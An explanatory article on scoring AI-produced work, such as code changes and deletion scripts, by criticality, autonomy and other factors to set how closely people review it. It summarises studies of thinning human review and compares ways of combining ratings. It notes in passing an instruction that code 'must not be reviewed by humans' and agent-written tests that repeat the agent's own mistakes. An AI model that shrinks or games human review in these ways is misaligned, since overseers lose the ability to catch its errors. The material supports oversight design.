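# Composite risk scores for AI-produced work: setting oversight by artifact criticality and autonomy level

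## What is an artifact risk score, and why not review everything alike?

An artifact risk score is a number or grade that an organisation gives to a piece of AI-produced work to decide how carefully people should check it. An *artifact* is anything the AI system produces or changes, such as a code change, a report, a configuration file, or a record of a decision. Someone rates the artifact on a few factors and combines the ratings into one figure, a *composite score*. The factors that matter most here are criticality and autonomy level. *Criticality* is how much depends on the artifact working correctly, given its place in a larger system. *Autonomy level* is how far the AI system acts without a person approving each step.

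The organisation uses the score to place the artifact in a *tier*, a group of artifacts with scores in the same range that all get the same controls. Tiers differ in *governance intensity*, the amount and strictness of oversight. Artifacts in the lowest tier might get little more than automated tests. In the highest tier, a named person reads the work and signs for it before anyone uses it, and someone monitors what happens afterwards.

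### Four artifacts from one bank

Suppose a bank's software teams use coding agents, which are AI systems that accept a task in plain language, edit the files, run the tests and submit the result. One agent submits four artifacts in a single morning.

Suppose an AI agent at a bank produces four pieces of work. The first is an edit to a log message, a line of text that a server writes to an internal file so that engineers can trace faults. Customers never see it. The second changes the wording on the screen where customers transfer money. The code that moves the money stays the same, but customers will act on the new words. The third changes the credit-approval threshold, the cut-off that determines which loan applicants the bank accepts, and nobody can tell whether the new number is right by looking at it. The fourth is a script that deletes old records. If its date comparison is wrong, it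 will delete records the bank still needs, and the backups may not restore them.

Length is a poor guide to risk, since the threshold edit could well be the shortest of the four tasks. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026), a proposal for overseeing coding agents in regulated industries, uses a fictional bank with tasks very similar to three of these, but it has no counterpart to the deletion script.

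### What it costs to read everything

The bank could have a senior engineer read all four artifacts with the same care, but agents produce far more than four. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that large organisations lacked review capacity even before agents wrote any code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, a period in which the chief technology officer set a target of doubling output with AI. The unit of output was the pull request, a bundle of code changes that an author submits for review before it joins the shared codebase. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to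 only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%.

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the average code change at Meta grew 105.9% longer within a year and that each developer submitted 51% more changes. If both figures cover the same work, each developer produced roughly three times as much code. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

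Review also takes time from both the developer and the reviewer. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites research showing that a developer at Google spends about 60 minutes actively steering an average change through review, not counting the reviewer's time. The broadest measurement of delay is a working paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, which covers 655 firms up to August 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports the paper's finding that, at firms that adopted coding agents, pull requests rose by 35.7% and the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. The economists estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. An earlier edition of the paper put the average review at 7.03 days before adoption and 10.48 days after, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great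 at writing new code*.

Kang claims that reviewing every AI-generated artifact at the old speed cancels the whole gain from using AI. The measured effect is milder, perhaps because few firms review everything. Bhati cites a study of more than 100,000 developers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who estimate that autonomous agents raised the number of commits (saved code changes) by 180% but the number of finished software releases by only 30%. Review could explain some of that gap, but so could delays at other stages, such as testing and integration.

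Hiring more reviewers has limited benefit. In Chen and Stratton's data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. Woodruff infers that review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of a system, and that a firm cannot quickly increase that number by hiring.

Another option is to have AI review the work, as many firms have begun to do. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that received automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. But according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), AI adoption clears up low-level issues while making review more burdensome and shallower. Bhati raises the more basic question of how much independent evidence there is that a change is sound if one model writes it and another approves it.

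All of these figures are for code. Reports and decision records may differ, so it would be rash to apply the percentages to them.

### What slips through when nobody reads

Some firms have gone to the other extreme. *Level Up!* quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

The case against this is partly that reviewers catch faults. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that, in the earlier edition of the Harvard paper, the share of pull requests in which reviewers demanded changes nearly doubled after firms adopted agents. Without reviewers, at least some of those faults would have reached customers. Bhati also cites a Stanford dataset of 6,000 coding sessions with agents, in which the agents' code contained more security vulnerabilities than human-written code.

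Some evidence on the other side deserves some weight. Human review thinned at the company He and colleagues studied, but the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise, and neither did follow-up fixes. Chen and Stratton also found no significant change in bug reports, though reviewers at the firms they studied responded to the added volume by reading more closely, leaving 38.6% more comments per change. Woodruff suspects that firms willing to pay for engineering analytics, the source of the Harvard data, are more disciplined than most. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked open-source AI projects and, like He and colleagues, found that review had thinned. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on pull requests with traceable AI use and to 46% on other pull requests, so AI authorship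 cannot be the whole explanation.

He and colleagues read the flat error rates as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such counts miss outages and slow decay. Plausibly, most changes were safe to begin with, so skipping human review usually did no harm. That is reassuring about the bank's log message but much less so about its deletion script, because an average over 196,212 pull requests would barely change if one of them destroyed a bank's records.

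He et al. advise firms to decide in advance which pull requests may go through without human review. A composite risk score is one way to make that decision consistently. Kang instead sorts tasks with a fixed sequence of yes-or-no rules.

### System, action or artifact

Published scores for AI risk often rate different things under similar names, and confusing them leads to bad decisions about oversight.

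Many of these scores rate the AI system. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) computes an agent's score from six inputs: its autonomy level, the riskiest tool it can use, the sensitivity of its data, its exposure to the outside world, how long its memory persists, and how weak the controls on it are. Among the 13 open-source agents scored in the paper, AutoGPT had the highest score, at 71 out of 100. *Recursive Governance* (2026) also scores agents, rating impact from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5.

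A score can instead rate a single action. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes a score for each request an AI system makes to access a resource, and presents it as an unvalidated starting point for research. Meta's Diff Risk Score, which Adams and colleagues describe, rates the artifact by giving each code change its own value.

In the bank example, one agent wrote all four artifacts, so a score for the agent is the same for all four and doesn't help the reviewer decide which to open first. A very safe system can also produce a critical artifact. Even if the agent has no access to customer data and can only propose changes, its proposed credit threshold will decide who gets a loan once somebody accepts it. Conversely, an agent with sweeping permissions can produce artifacts that aren't critical, such as tidied log messages.

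Rating single actions would miss the deletion script in a different way. Saving a script to a file does almost no harm by itself. The damage comes later, when a scheduler runs the file, which may happen without any AI system involved.

The agent is still relevant to the artifact's score. Its autonomy level affects how many people looked at the work before it reached the reviewer, and that seems a good reason to count it as one input among several.

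### Judgement or recorded outcomes

Scores also differ in where their numbers come from. In a *heuristic score*, people choose the scales, weights and thresholds by judgement. AgentRiskBOM is an example. Dutta and Moharir say it is meant to sort agents and show what drives the risk, with expert review still to follow. A *statistical risk model* is fitted to recorded outcomes and estimates the probability or size of a loss. Meta's Diff Risk Score, for example, uses machine learning to predict how likely a code change is to cause trouble, chiefly a production incident (a failure in the live service). Such a model needs a history of changes and what went wrong after them, and some kinds of change may have little history, as when a bank has thousands of past log edits but only a handful of past changes to its credit threshold.

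The ratings inside a heuristic score usually sit on an *ordinal scale*, which gives an order but not the size of the gaps. For example, the impact scale in *Recursive Governance* gives a 1 to an agent that only retrieves information, a 5 to one that makes recommendations to a human decision-maker with real authority, and a 10 to one that can write directly to a trading system or a credit engine without human confirmation. Few people would dispute that order, but nothing in the descriptions shows that the last agent is exactly twice as harmful as the middle one. Ratings of 1, 2 and 50 would also be consistent with them.

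A statistical model can also be checked for *calibration*, the agreement between its stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 200 code changes a 5% chance of causing an incident, about ten of them should cause one. If thirty do, the model understates the risk threefold. A heuristic score of 14 out of 25 cannot be checked this way because it is not a probability.

*Discrimination* is the ability to rank harmful cases above harmless ones, and a heuristic score can compete on this measure. Adams and colleagues illustrate the aim of Meta's model with a case in which it flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If ten of 1,000 changes would cause an incident, reviewers who read the 100 flagged changes would see six of the ten, compared with an average of one if they read 100 changes picked at random. The other four would be among the 900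 unflagged changes.

A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated model leaves the ranking unchanged, but the probabilities are no longer calibrated. If 1% of all changes cause incidents, a model that assigns 1% to every change is calibrated but doesn't help a reviewer decide where to look. The bank needs only a good ranking to choose which of the morning's four artifacts the senior engineer should open first. To decide whether the deletion script may run with no human check, it needs more than a ranking, because it has to know roughly how likely the script is to delete the wrong records.

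## How is each factor rated?

To score the deletion script, a rater at the bank rates six factors from 1 to 5: the script's criticality, the autonomy level of the agent that wrote it, the harm a mistake would do, the chance of a mistake, how much the raters know, and how easily someone could check the script before it runs. There is no agreed wording for all six scales, so the table gives one set of descriptions that the bank could adopt.

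| Factor | A rating of 1 | A rating of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | No other program, process or decision uses the artifact | An essential service stops, or dozens of systems go wrong, without it |
| Impact | An internal nuisance that staff can fix within the hour | Permanent loss of important records, or serious harm to many customers |
| Likelihood | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar artifacts turn out wrong | More than 1 in 5 similar artifacts turn out wrong |
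| Uncertainty | Hundreds of recorded cases from the same setting | No record of anything similar, and no clear idea of what could go wrong |
| Verifiability | Only events after use will show whether the artifact is right | An independent automatic test settles the matter in minutes |
| Autonomy level | A person approves every step and sees what it will change | Nobody looks at the artifact before or after it takes effect |

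Ratings 2 to 4 need descriptions as well, or each rater will draw the lines in a different place. Verifiability runs the opposite way to the other five, because 5 is the reassuring end, so anyone who adds up the ratings has to reverse it first. (Engineers who do failure analysis avoid the problem with a detection rating that goes up as faults get harder to find.)

### Criticality and impact

Most of the evidence for an artifact's criticality is in the larger system that depends on it. A dependency map shows which programs call the code or read the file, the owners of business processes know which of those programs they rely on, and outage records show what stopped during the last outage. A quick test is to count what would stop if the artifact were missing.

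An artifact's rating can change even if the artifact doesn't. Suppose an agent writes a small file of exchange rates for a monthly internal report, and the rater gives it a 1. Six months later, the payments team starts reading from the file, so it now deserves a 5. Kang deals with this by moving work to a stricter tier as soon as it acquires a "new strategic dependency" or its scope expands. That only works if somebody notices that the payments team has started using the file, which is a good reason to generate the dependency map automatically.

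*Impact* is how much harm follows if this particular artifact is wrong. The *Appendix* on risk consequences from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency is a useful model because it describes five levels, from insignificant to severe, for each of eight kinds of risk. For privacy, the lowest level is a data-handling error that compromises nothing sensitive. The highest is a significant potential to expose sensitive information about a vast number of people, with a risk of identity theft.

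The bank shouldn't copy the table exactly, though. Its levels suit a national government. The severe level for business harm involves bankruptcies and major job losses, so even a disastrous run of the deletion script might be rated in the middle. The descriptions also use words such as "isolated" and "widespread", which presumably refer to how many people are hurt. A rater who takes "isolated" to mean "rare" would be mixing likelihood into the impact rating. Numbers such as "fewer than 10 customers" would make this mistake less likely.

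The kind of harm raters need to look for also depends partly on the kind of output. Tong, Cortês and colleagues (2025), in *A First-Principles Based Risk Assessment Framework and the IEEE P3396 Standard*, sort AI outputs into four types: those that simulate things people see or hear, such as fake videos; those that state facts; those that recommend or make decisions; and "control tokens", which are passwords, commands and other output that acts on a system directly. At the bank, the log message states a fact, the credit threshold makes decisions, and the deletion script is a command. Unlike a false statement, a faulty command can do harm without anyone believing it. Tong and colleagues give nearly the same example, in which a normally low-risk coding assistant produces a command to wipe data and someone runs it blindly. For the bank's script, the most useful evidence would be a recent test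 of whether the backups restore.

It is less obvious which mistake the rater should imagine. Most faults in the script would be minor, such as skipping a few records that it should delete, but a rare one would destroy records the bank must keep. The impact scale in *Recursive Governance* measures the maximum potential harm. That is simple, but a rater can imagine a way for almost any artifact to cause a disaster, and then almost everything gets a 5. A sensible limit is the worst outcome that the rater can explain step by step in writing. The likelihood rating must then refer to the same mistake. If a rater combines the harm of the rare fault with the frequency of the minor ones, the score describes a script that often destroys records the bank must keep, which nobody expects.

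Adding criticality and impact can easily count the same fact twice, because a mistake in an artifact often does harm through whatever depends on it. For example, every loan application passes through the credit threshold, so the threshold's criticality is 5. For the same reason, a wrong threshold would affect every applicant, so its impact is also 5.

In other cases, the ratings for criticality and impact differ. Nothing depends on the deletion script, and if it never ran, the bank would keep some old records for longer, so it gets 1 for criticality even though it gets 5 for impact. Conversely, forty programs might read the exchange-rate file, but if they all reject implausible values and use yesterday's rates instead, most errors in the file will do little harm. Both ratings are therefore worth keeping, provided that raters give a separate reason for each. Another way to handle overlap is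 to use the highest rating instead of adding the ratings together. The California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025) has assessors consider the system, the data and the business process, and then apply the highest level of the three, so overlap can't raise the result.

### Likelihood

*Likelihood* is how probable it is that the artifact is wrong or causes harm. Raters usually choose a band instead of an exact figure, and they need to know which of the two events they are rating. Suppose 10% of an agent's scripts contain a serious fault and reviewers catch 80% of the faulty ones. Then 2% of all its scripts get past review with a serious fault. A rating based on the 2% already includes the benefit of review, so lowering the score again because a script is easy to check or closely supervised counts that benefit twice. A score with separate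 ratings for verifiability and autonomy should therefore use the 10%, the chance that the artifact is wrong before review.

There is also a practical reason to rate risk before counting extra controls. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment* has assessors start with inherent risk, which exists with only the standard controls in place, rather than residual risk, which remains after extra controls are added. If the bank's script got a low rating because a senior engineer was going to read it, and that rating then excused the engineer from reading it, the low rating would no longer be justified.

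The best evidence is the share of similar artifacts that engineers later had to undo or repair. Test results, security scans and the agent's trace (the log of how it produced the work) add some evidence about the artifact itself. Kang requires all of these records even in the lowest tier, so a rater using that scheme would always have them.

Even a careful rater can underestimate how likely a long task is to fail. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) calculates that an agent that takes 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, completes the whole task correctly only 36.6% of the time. A rater who has watched the agent get many steps right would probably choose a low rating, even though the finished artifact deserves a 5. Real agents should often do better than this formula predicts because they can run tests and fix some of their mistakes, so their record on whole artifacts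 of similar length is better evidence than any per-step success rate.

### Uncertainty

*Uncertainty* is how little the raters know about the artifact, the system or the setting. Even a serious danger scores low on uncertainty if the raters understand it well.

Suppose the bank has run one kind of script 400 times, with 40 failures, and another kind 10 times, with one failure. Both have failed in 10% of runs, so both get a 4 for likelihood. But the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is about 7% to 13% for the first kind, and under 1% to about 45% for the second. The first kind therefore gets a 1 for uncertainty, while the second might get a 4. If the bank ran the second kind another 390 times on test data and it kept failing at the same rate, its uncertainty would fall to 1 and its likelihood would still be 4.

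A high likelihood rating is a reason to repair the script, whereas a high uncertainty rating is a reason to find out more, for example by running the script on a copy of the database.

To rate uncertainty, the rater should count comparable cases and list the assumptions behind the other ratings. The age of the evidence also matters. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft on how banks could document their agents' limits, points out that an agent's risk changes when its underlying model changes or it gains new tools or credentials. For example, a hundred good scripts from last year's model are only weak evidence about the scripts this year's model will write.

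A long record is harder to judge when it comes from a different setting. The bank may have run the deletion script 400 times on a database that stores dates in the British order, and now want to run it on one that uses the American order. The old runs never tested how the script handles American dates, which is where it is most likely to fail. Until someone has tested it on the new database, an uncertainty rating of about 4 would be more reasonable than the 1 a rater could easily give because of the long record.

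Organisations often mix uncertainty into likelihood without noticing. The Digital Transformation Agency tells assessors who are uncertain or disagree to choose the higher rating. This is reasonable when uncertainty isn't rated separately. When it is, a cautious rater can count limited evidence twice, by raising likelihood from 3 to 4 and then rating uncertainty 4. Raters who score both should give their middle estimate for likelihood and account for limited evidence only in the uncertainty rating.

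*CORTEX* (2025), a scoring scheme for AI vulnerabilities, represents uncertainty as a spread around the score. It assigns probability distributions to likelihood and impact, draws 1,000 random samples for each vulnerability, and reports how much the resulting scores vary. This has an advantage over a separate uncertainty rating because it shows that the true risk could be lower than the estimate as well as higher. However, the spread depends on the assigned distributions. For example, the group "Human-AI Escalation Failures" scored 0.543 with a standard deviation of only 0.015, but this small spread is evidence of precise knowledge only if those distributions were right.

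### Verifiability

*Verifiability* is how easily and reliably someone can check that the artifact is correct before anyone uses it. The bank's artifacts cover most of the range. An automatic test can confirm that the new log message appears in the right place and format. The deletion script is also fairly easy to check, despite the damage it could do, because an engineer can run it on a copy of the database and compare what it deletes with a list of what it should delete.

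A person has to check the wording on the transfer screen, because no test can show whether customers will misunderstand it. Someone who knows the product can probably judge it in a few minutes. Expert checks like this vary in quality, so the rater needs to know how often they work. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026), a proposed system for evaluating AI workflows inside firms, would plant known defects in the work and record what share the reviewers find. If reviewers find only three of ten planted defects, the artifact is hard to check, however many people read it.

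The bank can't tell whether the credit threshold is right until borrowers repay or default, which may take years. Even then the evidence is incomplete, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Testing the threshold on past loans helps a little, so its verifiability might be rated 2. Later outcomes can help correct future ratings, but they can't make an artifact more verifiable when someone has to approve it today.

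Liang uses "verifiability" more narrowly, to mean how far a machine can check the output, and separates it from novelty. A routine bug fix and a new algorithm with a test suite are both easy to check. A standard report is as routine as the bug fix, but a person has to read it. So a rater can't infer verifiability from how familiar the work is.

Another way to approach the question is to ask how far the artifact depends on the AI being right about the world. The OECD's online catalogue of AI tools includes a method built around this idea. The OECD's *AI Inherent Risk Scale (AIIRS)* entry carries a notice that the OECD has not vetted the tools it lists. The Oxford e-Research Centre's *Exploring AI in academic contexts* introduces the scale under the name of Mark Bassett, an academic at Charles Sturt University in Australia. The scale sorts tasks that use generative AI into low, medium and high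 risk on three criteria:

- Epistemic dependence is how far the task needs the AI's representations of the world to be correct for the result to be usable. Rewording a paragraph that the user wrote needs little of this, while listing the laws that apply to a new product needs a lot.
- Verifiability is the basis on which someone can check the output, which may be embedded, external or unsourced. On a natural reading, the material for an embedded check is in the task itself, an external check needs another source, and an unsourced output gives the checker nothing to compare it with.
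- Consequences of error are how far a wrong output affects decisions, records or outcomes, especially beyond the task itself.

One high rating puts the whole task in the high band. The third criterion is close to impact, but epistemic dependence has no counterpart among the six factors and is worth asking about before rating verifiability. If an agent proposes a credit threshold because "default rates have risen among young borrowers", the reviewer has to check that claim as well as the code. The bank couldn't use the scale as a ready-made score, because it covers tasks that a person directs, and the entry excludes autonomous and agentic systems.

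*Assistance to Autonomy* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reviewed 92 studies of AI agents in software development and concluded that output verifiability is the main enabler of agent adoption. Agents were most mature in the later phases of development, such as testing and deployment, where they can run something and see whether it worked. In the early phases, almost all the studies covered academic prototypes.

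That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited because only 13 of the 92 studies took place in industry. Few of those 13 cover coding or maintenance, even though the academic work on both relies mostly on running tests, so the pattern is imperfect. Published studies may also be a poor guide to adoption, since some firms already use coding agents heavily. The review covers where people use agents and doesn't show that easily checked work causes less harm, although it would be surprising if it didn't.

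Tests that the agent wrote itself can be especially misleading because they may repeat its mistakes. Suppose the bank must keep records for seven years after a customer closes an account, but the agent counts the seven years from the day the account opened. If it makes the same mistake in both the script and the tests, every test passes. The tests are quick and automatic but not reliable, so the artifact shouldn't get a 5 until somebody else has written a test from the original rule.

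### Autonomy level

Researchers have graded the autonomy of machines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these grades back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines remotely.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels of agent autonomy, each named after the user's role. At level 1, the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2, the user is a collaborator. The user and the agent both plan and do parts of the task, and the user can take over at any time. At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences. At level 4, the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs permission for a consequential action. At level 5, the user is an observer,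 who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch but has no other control.

Feng and colleagues stress that the level is a design choice. They describe how one agent, with the same model and tools, would carry out the same research request at all five levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also distinguishes autonomy, which is independence from the user, from capability, which is performance on benchmarks. A rater should therefore look at the agent's permissions and approval settings and ignore the model's capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes a system that reads engineering reports and could technically run at a higher level. Its operators allow it only to make recommendations, because nobody can check its outputs against an independent source or undo the installation of wrongly sized equipment down a well.

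Other scales measure how often a person reviews the work. In *Recursive Governance*, a person approves every action at level 1. At level 2, actions go ahead after a delay unless someone intervenes. At level 3, a person reads the combined logs daily. At level 4, a person sees only exceptions, and at level 5 nobody reviews individual actions. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, has four tiers. In the second, the AI produces the output and a person reviews all of it before delivery.

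These approaches can rate the same work very differently. Suppose an agent plans and writes the deletion script alone overnight, and an engineer must read and approve it in the morning. This is about level 4 of 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, since the engineer's only role is to approve, but tier 2 of 4 in *HAIF*. For scoring artifacts, a scale based on review seems more useful, because the bank mainly needs to know who will look at the script before it deletes anything. Level names can't be used to convert between scales, because the same name can mean different things. Feng and colleagues use "consultant" for the user's role at level 3, while Morris and colleagues, whose scale is reproduced in *Defining AI Agents*, use it for the AI's role at level 2.

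Autonomy also overlaps with likelihood. An agent that works alone for hours gets fewer corrections along the way, so more of its artifacts may be wrong. If the bank's error records come from agents working alone, the likelihood rating already includes this effect. The autonomy rating adds the chance that a mistake takes effect because nobody is looking for it, while verifiability covers whether someone who looked could catch it.

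Rating scales can count the same factor twice. *Recursive Governance* includes the lack of human confirmation in its description of the top impact rating, but confirmation is a matter of autonomy, which the scheme also rates. Adding a confirmation step would therefore lower both ratings, even though a wrong action would do as much harm as before.

### Why more autonomy can mean less risk

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, calls for controls to become more rigorous as the level rises. This is a reasonable default if the reviewer is good, because removing a good reviewer removes a chance to catch mistakes.

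Hsu and colleagues question that assumption. They define five tiers of autonomy, T0 to T4, partly by what happens when the agent cannot continue. At T3, the agent handles the whole task but hands over to a person when it is unsure. At T4, nobody approves actions as they happen. Software blocks anything outside set limits, and if the system fails, it enters a safe state that its owners have tested, for instance by halting and undoing its changes. Their example is card-fraud software that approves or declines payments within milliseconds. They argue that a well-designed T4 system may be safer than a T3 system with an unreliable human fallback, because people who supervise a competent machine tend to become slow and inattentive.

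As a hypothetical example of how this could happen, suppose 100 of 10,000 proposed actions are faulty. A supervisor who has stopped paying attention might catch 5 of them, while the software limits might block 90. If the supervisor were alert and caught 95, the T3 system would be safer.

The argument rests on human-factors research, including studies of drivers who must take over from an automated car, rather than on a direct comparison of agents at the two tiers. Software limits are also imperfect, because they only block faults that somebody foresaw. A limit of 1,000 deletions per run would stop the script from emptying the database, but not from deleting 900 of the wrong records. Still, an approval that nobody thinks about is probably not worth much.

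Feng and colleagues also note that if a level 4 agent can do something dangerous as soon as the user clicks "approve", its risk is similar to that of an agent that needs no click at level 5, the highest level on their scale.

Risk also depends on the stakes, so a more autonomous system isn't always riskier. Hsu and colleagues note that a fully autonomous agent that can only read data is less risky, judged by its possible actions alone, than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Access to sensitive data could change that ranking. Ali and colleagues keep autonomy and consequences on separate scales for a similar reason. In their pilot at a global bank, they rated drafting credit memos at the second-lowest of five autonomy levels but the second-highest of four consequence levels.

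A rater should base the autonomy score on who approves what, and read the approval logs as well as the settings. Settings that require an engineer to approve every step suggest a score of 1, but if the logs show that engineers approve everything within two seconds and never change a line, a 4 would be more accurate. Hsu and colleagues would similarly reclassify such a deployment from T2, where a person approves every material action, to T3. They also suggest occasionally inserting harmless but wrong proposals to see how many the reviewers catch.

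The card-fraud system still gets a 5 for autonomy if nobody reviews its decisions, however safe it is. Its tested limits belong in the impact rating, because they cap the damage a wrong decision can do.

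## How are the ratings combined into one score?

Organisations combine ratings in four main ways. They can add the ratings, often giving some factors more weight than others, multiply them, take only the highest, or work through an ordered list of if-then rules until one applies. The choice matters because different methods can rank the same artifacts differently, even when the ratings are the same.

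### The same ratings in three different orders

Suppose the bank's agent submits the same four kinds of artifact a few months later. The credit-threshold edit now only enters a figure that the credit committee has already approved, so the only possible mistake is a typing error, which anyone can spot by comparing two numbers. The deletion script has become harder to judge, because a nightly job now waits for the disk space it frees, the bank has managed to restore only some of the affected records from backup, and nobody has an up-to-date copy of the database to test on.

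In the table, difficulty of checking is 6 minus the verifiability rating. The bank leaves out autonomy because one agent wrote all four artifacts under the same approval settings.

| Artifact | Criticality | Impact | Likelihood | Uncertainty | Difficulty of checking | Sum | Product | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log message | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Transfer screen | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 72 | 3 |
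| Credit threshold | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 13 | 25 | 5 |
| Deletion script | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 17 | 432 | 4 |

The log message ranks last under every rule, but the credit threshold ranks second by sum, third by product and first by maximum.

The artifact with two 5s and three 1s has a sum of 13, just ahead of the transfer screen's 12. Its product is only 25, because multiplying by 1 changes nothing, while the screen's 2s and 3s multiply to 72. So a product can rank an artifact that is mildly worrying in every respect above one that is very worrying in two. The maximum uses only the highest rating, so an artifact with a single 5 gets the same score as one with five 5s.

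It is hard to say which order is right. If a typing error is the only danger, the threshold's low rank by product seems reasonable. But the product is very sensitive to mistakes in the ratings. If the threshold's likelihood should have been 3, its product triples to 75 and it overtakes the screen. Its sum rises only from 13 to 15, so it stays second, and its maximum stays at 5.

Weights can change the order too. With equal weights, the deletion script outscores the credit threshold 17 to 13. If the bank counts criticality and impact double, the script still leads, 24 to 23. If it counts them triple, the threshold leads, 33 to 31. Two managers who agree that consequences matter most could therefore send the senior engineer to different artifacts first, and it isn't clear what evidence would settle their disagreement.

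Including autonomy would not affect the order under a sum or a product, since every artifact would get the same extra points or multiplier. Under the maximum, however, it could erase the differences between artifacts. If the autonomy rating were 4, the log message, the transfer screen and the deletion script would all score 4.

With if-then rules, the bank might put any artifact with an impact of 5 in the top tier, any other artifact with a difficulty of 4 or more in the middle tier, and the rest in the bottom tier. This puts the threshold at the top, the script in the middle and the other two at the bottom. The bank doesn't have to decide how many points of likelihood make up for a point of impact, but the rules don't rank artifacts within a tier. If forty artifacts reach the top tier in one morning, the engineer has to choose between them some other way.

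All three arithmetic rules require raters to use the scales consistently. Even if they do, adding or multiplying ordinal ratings may not make sense.

### Averages and weighted sums

An average is a sum divided by the number of ratings, so it has the same strengths and faults. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, propose one called the Agency-Risk Index for deciding how closely to monitor an AI agent. It covers autonomy, adaptability (how far the agent changes its behaviour in response to feedback) and continuity (how far it keeps information from one session to the next). Each of these dimensions has four capabilities, and a rater scores each capability from 0 to 3, so a dimension can get up to 12 points:

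Agency-Risk Index = (autonomy ÷ 12 + adaptability ÷ 12 + continuity ÷ 12) ÷ 3

A result up to 0.25 puts the agent in the lowest of four tiers. The next two tiers go up to 0.50 and 0.75, and a result above 0.75 puts it in the top tier.

Suppose an agent deletes old bank records every night with nobody watching, never learns from feedback and keeps no memory. It gets 12 for autonomy and 0 for both adaptability and continuity, so its index is 0.33, in the second-lowest tier. A recipe assistant with a long memory might get 3 for autonomy, 9 for adaptability and 12 for continuity, for an index of 0.67. The recipe assistant lands a tier higher, even though it can do much less harm, because the index has no term for impact.

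Wang and colleagues weight the dimensions equally because each one requires a different kind of control. For example, autonomy requires limits on what the agent may do, while adaptability requires monitoring of its behaviour. They also say that a highly autonomous agent that doesn't adapt poses a different kind of risk from a highly adaptive agent with no memory. That seems right, but it is a reason not to average the ratings. An agent with full marks on one dimension and zero on the other two scores 0.33, whichever dimension it is. The three separate figures would be more useful for choosing controls.

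Averages can also hide one severe rating among many mild ones. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) scores a single action by an agent. It rates the action from 0 to 1 on risk dimensions such as privacy and fairness, in each context where the dimension applies, then takes a weighted average and multiplies it by 100. In its sample bands, an action scoring below 30 goes ahead automatically, and one scoring above 60 goes to a person.

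Suppose an action has ten equally weighted dimensions and one context. It gets 0.1 on nine dimensions and 1.0, the worst possible rating, on the tenth. Its score is 19, so it goes ahead. An action with 0.19 on all ten dimensions also scores 19.

To tell such cases apart, Satta Chiris and Mishra also calculate the variance, which measures how spread out the ratings are. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.27 for the action with one terrible rating and 0 for the other. When the average is low but the variance is high, they recommend a targeted review of the outlying ratings. This is a sensible fix as long as a high variance can stop an action. The sample bands depend on the average alone, so a firm that adopted only the bands would let through the action with the terrible rating.

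The example weights are also a concern. Universal dimensions get 50% of the weight, field-specific dimensions 40%, and action-specific dimensions 10%. At the bank, a danger specific to deleting records could therefore add at most 10 points out of 100, however bad it was.

*CORTEX* uses a weighted sum with six terms, each between 0 and 1, to score a type of AI failure in a given setting. With the default weights, the formula is:

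score = 0.35 × severity + 0.15 × context + 0.15 × governance + 0.10 × technical exposure + 0.10 × environment + 0.15 × residual risk

Context is the sensitivity of the people and uses involved, environment is how exposed the deployment is, and residual risk is the risk that remains after existing safeguards. Severity combines likelihood and impact, each rated up to 5. The published scores match the curve 1 − e^(−3 × likelihood × impact ÷ 25), where e is about 2.718.

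Likelihood and impact account for only 35% of the weight. For a general-purpose chatbot, the other five terms add up to 0.438 for every failure type, so "Feedback Loop Abuse" scores 0.438 with a likelihood of 0. Discriminatory outcomes, with the top rating for both likelihood and impact, score 0.770. This is the highest score of the 29 failure types, but more than half of it comes from the other five terms.

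The curve flattens as risk rises, although according to the paper it makes high-risk combinations escalate disproportionately. When likelihood times impact goes from 5 to 10, severity rises from 0.451 to 0.699, but when it goes from 20 to 25, severity rises only from 0.909 to 0.950. High-risk failures therefore get similar scores, even though they are the ones a risk team most needs to tell apart.

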